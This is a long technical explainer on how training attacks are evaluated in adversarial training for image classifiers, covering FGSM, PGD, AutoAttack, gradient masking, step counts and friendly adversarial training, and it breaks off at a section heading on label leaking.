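# Measuring how useful an attack is for adversarial training

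## Adversarial training and the usual way to score an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a defence against such inputs. While the model learns, an attack program alters the training inputs to make the model fail, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers keep proposing new attacks to use in this training. To show that a new attack is an improvement, they usually train a model with it and report how well the finished model resists attack.

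Such a comparison involves two attacks. The training attack, also called the inner attack, makes adversarial examples during training. The test attack measures how robust the trained model is. Both must stay within a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attack may make to an input. Work on images mostly limits the change to each colour value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). With ε = 8/255, an attack may change each value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated test attack and budget.

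*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation, based on linear models, of why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though each input changes by only ε. Even a thumbnail photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, has 3,072 inputs. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

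### The objective and its two loops

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

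In code, the formula becomes two nested loops. The program runs the training attack on a batch of training images, using the current weights. It then treats the alterations as fixed and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent to reduce the loss on the altered images. This changes the model slightly, so the program has to start the attack again for the next batch.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports this procedure. If the inner loop finds the exact maximum, a small step against the weight gradient at that point lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the inner loop finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The theorem also gives good reason to expect that a better inner search makes a better training attack, but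 it does not guarantee this when the search is inexact.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network. The approximation is poor wherever the loss surface bends sharply within the budget.

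Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and corrects its course after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-10, which takes ten steps, remains a common training attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses it with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Ten steps of that size add up to 20/255, enough to cross the allowed range from one side to the other.

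PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested how much its results vary by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places, but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a model robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

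Their results also show how much robust accuracy depends on the test attack. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

### AutoAttack

A weak test attack flatters the model. Any search that misses the worst change gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) points out. To make weak testing less common, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

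- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the loss most classifiers train on. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares the model's raw class scores and does not change when someone rescales them. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into another class, again with nine target classes.
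- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that sees only the model's output scores and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This matters because a single attack can fail completely. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the logits-ratio attack. Across 49 models from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test.

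AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench relies on it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models there at the 8/255 budget. Not everyone runs the full version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40, which lets some borderline images survive. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore fully specified only when the settings are also reported.

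### The usual score

Let R(A,B) be the accuracy, under test attack B, of a model trained with attack A. The usual score compares A with a baseline training attack A₀:

$$U(A;B) = R(A,B) - R(A_0,B)$$

Everything else should stay the same, including the architecture, data, number of epochs, optimiser, stopping rule and budget. This condition is demanding because changing the training recipe can affect robust accuracy as much as changing the attack.

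In a typical comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trains one network architecture on CIFAR-10 with four single-step attacks and tests the results with AutoAttack. At 8/255, its own proposal, ℓᵖ-FGSM, reaches 42.43% accuracy. N-FGSM, a version of FGSM with strong added noise, reaches 41.65%, and RS-FGSM, which uses a random start, reaches 35.77%. Plain FGSM ends at 0.00% because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. The usefulness of ℓᵖ-FGSM is 6.66 points if RS-FGSM is the baseline but only 0.78 points if N-FGSM is. The scores of ℓᵖ-FGSM and N-FGSM each varied by about half a point over three training runs, so the smaller advantage is hard to tell from random variation.

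The choice of B can change the size of the score and even reverse the ranking, as in the following invented example. B₁ is a weak test attack and B₂ is a strong one.

| Training attack | Accuracy under B₁ | Usefulness under B₁ | Accuracy under B₂ | Usefulness under B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ (baseline) | 50% | – | 46% | – |
| A₁ | 56% | +6 | 47% | +1 |
| A₂ | 53% | +3 | 49% | +3 |

Someone who tests with B₁ will recommend A₁, and someone who tests with B₂ will recommend A₂. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

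A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Write R\*(A) for the true robust accuracy, the one a perfect test attack would find, and G(A,B) for the amount by which B overstates it. Then

$$U(A;B) = \big[R^*(A) - R^*(A_0)\big] + \big[G(A,B) - G(A_0,B)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the researcher wants to know. The second is an error term, which is zero only if B overstates both models' robustness by the same amount. If B₂ in the table finds every adversarial example, then B₁ overstates the baseline by 4 points, A₂ by 4 and A₁ by 9. The error term therefore accounts for 5 points (9 − 4) of A₁'s apparent 6-point gain.

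*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) defined the same gap in terms of loss and called it a model's "obscurity" to an attack. The gap can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of test its inventors had used, but less than 10% under a stronger attack.

### Three meanings of a good attack

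People who call an attack "strong" or "good" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The simplest way to score an attack is to run it against a fixed model and count the errors. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used a one-step attack called Step-LL, a relative of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. An undefended network misclassified 69.6% of the altered images. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 80.0%.

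An attack solves the inner maximisation well if it comes close to the highest loss available within the budget. An attack can succeed often and still fall far short of that loss. FAB, for example, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it stops on or near the boundary between two classes. A point deeper inside the wrong class would usually have a higher loss.

U(A;B) tries to measure how much a model benefits from being trained on an attack, which only training can reveal. Adding a random step made the one-step attack more successful against every fixed model that Tramèr and colleagues tried. Yet when they trained a network on FGSM with such a step, using the MNIST handwritten digits, it scored above 90% against that same attack and 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Solving the inner problem better doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Mądry and colleagues trained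 very small networks with PGD, which solved the inner problem better than FGSM would have, and the networks learned to give the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered data.

### Why testing with the training attack is unsafe

The easiest choice of B is A itself, because the code is already there. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns against relying on this choice, because it is likely to overstate robustness. The warning holds even if A was the strongest known attack when training began. Training has tuned the model against A specifically, so A is probably no longer the strongest attack on this model.

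The outer loop of training minimises the loss on the examples that A produces, rather than the true worst-case loss. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a flexible model can lower the loss on A's examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within the budget raises the loss much, or its loss surface can bend sharply around each training image, so that A's search misses harmful changes that are close by.

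Against an ordinary ImageNet network, Step-LL reached on average 19% of the highest loss that a multi-step attack could find. Against an ImageNet network trained with Step-LL, it reached 7%. Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, which shows that training had made Step-LL a worse attack rather than simply teaching the model to recognise its examples.

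This is a form of gradient masking: the model's gradients become uninformative, so attacks that follow them fail although adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists its symptoms. One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks, or attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses. Allowing larger perturbations does not make attacks succeed more often, and even perturbations of unlimited size leave some images correctly classified. In the first FGSM experiments, too, attacks made without access to the model did slightly better. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier had an error rate of 17.9% on FGSM examples made against itself and 19.6% on examples made against an undefended model.

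Masking can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Tramèr and colleagues compared their Step-LL network with one that took some of its training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients training could not mask. Against Step-LL itself, the first network was more accurate, at 73.4% to 56.7%. Against the worst of a set of attacks transferred from networks that neither had trained against, it was less accurate, at 59.2% to 66.6%. The second network also trained for more epochs with smaller batches, so the choice of training examples may not explain the whole difference. Each network did best on the test closest to its own training, and the two were about equally weak against multi-step attacks with full access to the model.

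PGD is much less prone to this. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference depended on masked gradients, and judged that adversarial training with PGD did not. But a PGD-trained model is not immune. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared models that differed only in the loss that PGD maximises during training. One used cross-entropy, and the other used the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. Under a 40-step PGD test that also maximised the margin loss, the margin-trained model had the higher accuracy, 54.72% against 53.87%. Under a stronger suite built around AutoAttack's Auto-PGD, it fell to 48.79%, while the cross-entropy model kept 50.80%. This two-point gap is much larger than the 0.23-point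 spread that Gowal and colleagues measured over ten runs of the cross-entropy baseline.

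## How strong should the training attack be? Experiments with the number of steps

The simplest way to strengthen PGD as a training attack is to give it more steps, since each step is another chance to find a change that raises the loss. To see how much this helps, researchers retrain one network with different numbers of attack steps, K, and run the same test attack on every version.

The attack steps also make adversarial training slow. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more pair. Training with PGD-10 therefore takes 11 pairs of passes per batch, while training with two steps takes three. If two steps were enough, training would need almost three quarters less computation.

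### Diminishing returns on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues ran this experiment with a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, at a budget of 8/255. They trained one set of networks on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 similar images that a separate classifier had labelled. They tested the networks with their strong suite of attacks built around Auto-PGD.

| Steps in the training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
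|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Robust accuracy rises with every increase in the number of steps K, with or without the extra images. The gain from one step to two is by far the largest. Going from 2 to 16 steps adds 3.56 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 4.94 points with the extra images. Going from 8 to 10 steps adds 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 adds 0.51. The paper's text gives a gain of 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, but the accuracies in its table differ by only 2.14.

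The gain of 0.51 points from 10 to 16 steps is close to the limit of what this experiment can detect. The ten-step network is the baseline whose accuracy varied by 0.23 points over ten runs. Gowal and colleagues trained each of the other networks twice and kept the run that did better on a separate set of validation images. If the spread is the same at 16 steps, keeping the better of two runs raises the result by at most about 0.13 points on average. Most of the gain would remain, and the networks with extra images show a similar gain of 0.46 points. The improvement is probably real, but it requires 17 pairs of passes per batch instead of 11. Gowal and colleagues defended their default of ten steps in a footnote, where they wrote that more steps had brought no significant improvement.

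The step size also changed with the number of steps. For up to four steps, it was set so that the steps added up to 10/255. From eight steps on, it stayed at 0.007, or about 1.8/255, so the total distance an attack could travel grew to about 14/255 with eight steps, 18/255 with ten and 29/255 with sixteen. An attack that starts at a random point may have to travel up to 16/255 to reach the best point in the allowed range. The two-step and four-step attacks therefore could not always reach it, and some of the gain from four steps to eight may come from the extra distance rather than the extra steps.

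Clean accuracy, by contrast, mostly falls as the number of steps increases, from about 88% with two or four steps to about 85% to 86% with eight or more. Someone who cares about both clean and robust accuracy might reasonably choose four steps.

### Steps are only a rough measure of strength

Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations. They ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. Beyond a certain point, extra steps barely change the attack. Changing the attack's objective can matter more, as two sets of experiments with a fixed number of steps show.

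In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) compared three training attacks that each take a single step from a random starting point. The first pushes the image away from its correct class, as FGSM does. The second pushes it towards the wrong class to which the model assigns the highest probability, which they call the most confusing class. The third pushes it towards the least probable class, as Step-LL does.

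Wang and Zhang first ran attacks with all three goals, without the random start, against three fixed networks. The least-likely attack was clearly the weakest. The networks still classified 70.7% to 80.1% of its images correctly, compared with 44.0% to 63.9% for the other two attacks. It was also the worst to train on, as the network trained on it kept 34.1% accuracy in a seven-step test, while the networks trained on the other two kept 46.4% and 46.8%. Here, success against a fixed model predicted which attack would be least useful for training, but did not distinguish between the other two, which were about equally strong and equally useful.

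Besides the margin loss, Gowal and colleagues tried training with a ten-step PGD attack that maximizes the change in the model's predicted probabilities. Compared with the cross-entropy attack, this lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.53% and raised clean accuracy from 84.85% to 88.21%, about as large an effect as going from eight steps back to four.

They also tried the reverse swap in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that fits the clean images and penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered images. The TRADES attack normally maximises these differences. Replacing it with a cross-entropy attack raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% on CIFAR-10 alone, but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% with the extra images. The best goal for the attack therefore depends on the training loss, and possibly on the amount of data.

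### How much a weaker attack costs on ImageNet

How much accuracy under attack is lost by cutting training steps also depends on what else is in the training batch. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with 30, 20, 10 or 5 attack steps under five training strategies. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 colour scale, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Their test attack took 2,000 steps and pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the accuracy under this attack.

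| What the model trains on | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 39.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial and clean images | 20.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 23.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial and clean images, normalised separately | 38.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 35.3% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 32.9% |

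Logit pairing adds a loss term that pushes the model to give similar raw class scores to a clean image and its altered copy. Normalisation means batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch.

Xie and Yuille think that batch normalisation explains the collapse in the second and third rows. Clean and adversarial images produce clearly different means and variances inside the network, so a batch that mixes them has statistics that fit neither. Keeping separate statistics for the two kinds of image restored most of the lost robustness, and so did replacing batch normalisation with a method that treats each image on its own. The network without batch normalisation kept 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step test.

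Going from 30 training steps to 5 therefore reduces robustness by 3.3 points when the model trains only on adversarial images, but eliminates it when the model trains on mixed batches. A researcher who tried a five-step attack only with mixed batches would conclude that it is useless, while one who trained only on adversarial images would accept the 3.3-point loss because training takes about a fifth of the computing time.

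A weak test attack would have hidden these results. Xie and Yuille discovered the effect while trying to reproduce an earlier result with logit pairing. Under a 10-step test, the network trained with 10 steps scored 47.3% and the one trained with 30 steps scored 48.8%, so the stronger training attack seemed to add 1.5 points. Under the 2,000-step test they scored 3.3% and 23.0%, a difference of 19.7 points. The 10-step test overstated the robustness of the first network by 44 points and the second by 26.

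They also changed the optimiser, the learning rate, the starting point of the attack and the size of the network, one after another, while still training with ten steps. Accuracy ranged from 38.1% to 50.2% under the ten-step test, but only from 0.7% to 3.3% under the 2,000-step test. The network that scored 50.2% under the ten-step test scored 0.8% under the 2,000-step test.

Two conditions limit these results. The collapse with mixed batches depends on the large budget. At a budget of 8, Xie and Yuille found that networks trained this way remain robust to strong attacks even with ordinary batch normalisation. The test attack also had to reach one randomly chosen class, which is much harder than causing any misclassification. Wang and Zhang's comparison on ImageNet includes a closely related 152-layer network, also trained with 30 steps and random target classes. It kept 41.7% accuracy under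 a 100-step attack with random targets, but 7.3% when any error counted as a success. The figures in the table are therefore good for comparing strategies against a targeted attack, but they are much higher than the accuracy that would remain against an unrestricted one.

### Two steps in place of seven

The best-known evidence against long training attacks is the experiment that opens Wang and Zhang's paper. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the training attack. One attack took seven steps of 2/255, the setting Mądry and colleagues had used, and the other took two steps of 8/255.

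| Test attack | Trained with seven steps | Trained with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| FGSM | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| PGD, seven steps | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD-20 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| PGD-100 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

They concluded that a stronger attack during training does not necessarily lead to a more robust model. The differences are small, but they grow as the test gets harder, from zero under FGSM to one point under PGD-100. It is unclear what a much stronger test would show.

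The closest evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues, who used the same network architecture and a much stronger test. Their two-step network was 2.3 points behind their eight-step network. The comparison with Wang and Zhang is inexact because Gowal and colleagues used smaller steps in their two-step attack and a different stopping rule. Allowing for those differences, Wang and Zhang's finding holds in a weaker form. Training with two steps gives a model about 95% of the robust accuracy that eight steps do, but the gap is more than twice the one measured with PGD-100.

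Wang and Zhang's idea, based on this experiment, did much worse. They measured how steeply the loss changes around each test image, using the squared length of its gradient. The average was 395.0 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They reasoned that robustness might come from a flat loss surface rather than from fitting the hardest examples. If so, an attack that takes little compute might be enough, as long as training also flattened the surface.

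Their method, Bilateral Adversarial Training, alters both the image and its label:

- The image takes a single step from a random starting point towards the most confusing class.
- The label normally gives all its weight to the correct class. The method moves some of this weight to the wrong classes, and most of it to those that the model considers least probable. In the main experiments, the correct class keeps at least nine times as much weight as any other.

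If every wrong class received the same share, this would be label smoothing, a common trick in ordinary training.

In the reported results, the best version, trained with a budget of 4/255, kept 63.7% accuracy under PGD-100 at the full budget of 8/255, compared with 47.2% for the seven-step baseline. It kept 61.4% with 1,000 test steps, and 59.3% when the attack maximised the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. On this evidence, training with one step and altered labels was more useful than training with seven steps, by about 16 points under PGD-100.

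Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on two published models from the paper. It reduced one model's accuracy from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and the other's from 58.6% to 29.35%. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, which the new method was supposed to outperform, had 44.04% accuracy on the same test.

The results from the separate parts of AutoAttack show that the original tests missed many errors because of the loss they used. On the model with the reported 66.9%, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 69.62% accuracy, so it found no more errors than the original tests had. The version with the logits-ratio loss left 29.73%. Wang and Zhang had increased the number of test steps tenfold, as many guidelines recommend, but this lowered accuracy under the cross-entropy attack by only a little over two points, while changing the loss lowered it by about forty.

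The failure is also evidence against using gradient size to measure robustness. On CIFAR-10, the average squared gradient of the Bilateral model was less than half that of the multi-step baseline. A small gradient can mean that no small change to the input raises the loss much, but it can also be a sign of gradient masking. Wang and Zhang themselves noted in an appendix that gradient size separates defended from undefended models but cannot rank the defended ones.

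Bilateral Adversarial Training changed the number of steps, the attack's goal, the budget and the labels all at once, and AutoAttack tested only the combination, so it is unclear which change caused the poor result. None of this shows that short training attacks are themselves the problem. Croce and Hein also did not test the plain two-step network from the opening experiment.

The same package gave contradictory results on ImageNet, where a single step failed at the budget of 16, so Wang and Zhang had to use two. They compared their 152-layer network with the related 30-step network mentioned above. Under an attack with random target classes, the two-step network scored 26.6% and the 30-step network 41.7%. When the attack could cause any error, they scored nearly the same, at 7.4% and 7.3%. Both tests used the cross-entropy loss, which had proved misleading for this method on CIFAR-10.

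### Stopping as soon as the model is fooled

An attack can also vary its number of steps from image to image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed Friendly Adversarial Training, which stops the attack shortly after the model makes a mistake. The idea is that the worst case can be too hard to learn from. A full PGD attack may push an image of a cat so far that, inside the network, it lands among ordinary images of dogs. The model must then learn to classify this point as a cat and its neighbours as dogs. Zhang and colleagues call this "cross-over mixture". In a small network they trained on two classes, full 20-step attacks heavily mixed the classes in one of the last layers, while attacks that stopped at the first mistake mixed them much less.

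The method replaces the inner maximisation with a different search. Among all allowed changes that clearly fool the model, it looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'}\; L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{k}L(\theta,x',k)\ge\rho$$

The search covers every x′ within the budget, and k runs over the classes. With the cross-entropy loss, the condition requires the model to assign some wrong class at least e^ρ times the probability of the correct one. If the attack finds no mistake, it behaves like ordinary PGD and returns an example with high loss.

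In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate this with a small change to PGD. The program has a maximum of K steps and a tolerance τ, which is the number of extra steps it may take after the first mistake:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop.
3. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
4. Take a normal PGD step and go back to the check, unless K steps are used up.

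Suppose K is 10 and the model first misclassifies the image after the fourth step. With τ = 0 the attack stops there, and with τ = 1 it stops after the fifth. With τ = 10 it becomes ordinary PGD-10. If the model already misclassifies an image before the attack starts, the attack with τ = 0 does not change it, so the model trains on the original.

The attack also gets stronger during training without a preset schedule. Early on, a step or two will fool the model. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, and Zhang and colleagues saw the average number rise over the epochs. Using fewer steps at the start saves computing time.

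They also gave a theoretical argument. Robust accuracy counts an image as an error once any allowed change makes the model misclassify it, and raising the loss further does not affect that count. An upper bound on the robust error can therefore use the lowest loss among the misclassified points (plus ρ) instead of the highest. This bound is tighter than the usual one, but that alone does not show that training on it produces a better model, so the argument still depends on the experiments.

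Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and stopped improving at about τ = 2. Their main comparison used a large network with a training budget of 8/255. Friendly training reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard adversarial training. Its lead was more than nine points under FGSM but only 0.33 points under PGD-20. The figures for standard training come from Mądry and colleagues rather than a new run with the same recipe, so small differences are hard to interpret.

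Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, made the missing comparison between full PGD and the early-stopped version. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a single recipe and changed only the attack. In the early-stopped runs, they raised the tolerance by one at two points during training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
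|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early, tolerance raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Stopped early, tolerance raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Stopped early, tolerance raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Stopping early raises clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowers robustness by less than a point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. PGD-10 overstates the robustness of the early-stopped networks by one to two points more than that of the standard network. It also leads to the wrong choice of schedule. The version that raises the tolerance at epochs 40 and 100 looks the most robust of the three under PGD-10, but the 40-and-70 version is more robust under AutoAttack.

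Pang and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary over repeated runs, but their other experiments give a rough idea. Six variants with a gentler start to training, which made little difference, all scored between 48.12% and 48.48% under AutoAttack. A fall of 1.9 points or more is much larger than that 0.36-point spread.

The retest confirms that friendly training raises clean accuracy, but contradicts the claim that it does so without any loss of robustness. The trade-off is similar to that of simply using fewer steps. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, going from ten steps to four raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9. Friendly training's trade-off is slightly better, although the networks and training recipes differ too much for a close comparison.

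### A larger budget instead of more steps

Allowing an attack to make larger changes also strengthens it. Researchers can train with a bigger budget than the one they test with, and early stopping looks more useful in that setting. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, where colour values run from 0 to 1, and tested it at 8/255, or about 0.03. With full PGD, robust accuracy rose slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the training budget passed 0.06. With early stopping, it held up to much larger budgets. This fits their explanation, since a larger budget lets the attack push images further into the regions of other classes. On the larger network, friendly training with twice the test budget raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.13% to 49.86% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Given what happened in the retest at the normal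 budget, this gain needs checking with AutoAttack too.

Gowal and colleagues tried smaller increases in the training budget and evaluated them with their strong test. A 10% increase raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 50.80% to 51.65%, and a 20% increase raised it to 51.81%. These gains are at least as large as the gain from going from 10 to 16 steps, and they require no extra computing time. With the extra images, the gain shrank to about a third of a point. A larger budget helped TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but hurt it when they added the extra images.

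Wang and Zhang had found the opposite. Their models did best when trained with half the test budget. But the models that failed so badly under AutoAttack were the ones trained with this smaller budget, so it probably looked better because the tests were weak.

### When weaker attacks win because data are scarce

In all the experiments so far that used a strong test, weakening the training attack reduced robustness or made little difference. But *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) describes a setting where training on weaker attacks gives better robust accuracy, and training without any attack can give the best.

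The setting combines few training examples with a "directed attack", which uses its whole budget to remove information about the correct class. Examples are a sticker on a stop sign and motion blur on a flying bird. People can still recognise the object, but less of the information that identifies it is left. A typical ℓ∞ attack instead spreads tiny changes over the entire image.

Clarysse and colleagues proved the effect for a linear classifier. Each example has d inputs and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The first input is the signal, which equals +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and the others are random noise. The attack may change only the signal, by up to ε < r/2, so the correct label never changes. There are n < d − 1 training examples, and the classifier separates the two classes in the altered training data with the widest possible margin.

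With so few examples and so many noise inputs, a classifier can tell the training examples apart by their noise alone. The widest-margin solution uses both signal and noise, in proportion to how much separation each provides. The training attack moves the classes closer together along the signal, from a distance of r to r − 2ε, and leaves the noise untouched. The signal's weight in the solution shrinks accordingly:

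$$\hat{\theta}\;\propto\;\big(r-2\varepsilon_{\text{train}},\;\;2\gamma u\big)$$

Here u is a direction in the noise inputs and γ is the margin that the noise alone provides. The stronger the training attack, the more the classifier relies on noise, which is worthless for new examples. The resulting robust error is

$$\text{Err}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\varphi}\right)$$

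where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity φ does not depend on the training budget. It grows with the test budget and with the ratio of inputs to examples. As ε_train rises towards r/2, the fraction goes to zero and the error climbs to 50%, the level of guessing.

An illustrative case has 1,000 inputs, 50 examples, r = 12, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a test attack that moves the signal by 4.5. With these values, φ is about 3. Ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2%, and adversarial training with the matching budget of 4.5 gives about 31%.

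With little data, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, even though it is meant to increase it, because a classifier can fail the robust test in two ways. It can be wrong before the attack, or the attack can change its answer. Adversarial training makes the answers harder to change, but with little data it adds more errors of the first kind than it prevents of the second.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks and photographs. One experiment used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the attack darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attack blacked out a 2 × 2 patch of the image,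 adversarial training did worse than ordinary training until the sample was large enough.

Gradient masking cannot explain these results, because the tests did not use gradients. There were so few possible attacks that the test program could try every position of the square, every strength of blur, and 65 levels of brightness, which is more thorough than the tests behind most findings about training attacks.

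In the black-square experiments, Clarysse and colleagues also varied how many positions the training attack tried, while keeping its budget fixed. The attack used the gradient to pick promising positions for the square, tried each of them and kept the one with the highest loss. Trying more positions brought the attack closer to the true worst case but raised the trained network's robust error. In this setting, a better solution to the inner maximisation made the attack less useful for training. Their theory predicts this, because a more thorough search covers the informative part of the image more often. With enough training images, however, adversarial training beats ordinary training against the same black squares.

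## Single-step attacks: sudden collapse and measures that warn of it

A single-step training attack needs only two forward-backward passes per batch, so researchers have kept trying to make it work. Many of their attempts produced a model that resisted the training attack very well but barely resisted stronger attacks. An early sign of this problem was an implausibly good test result.

### Label leaking

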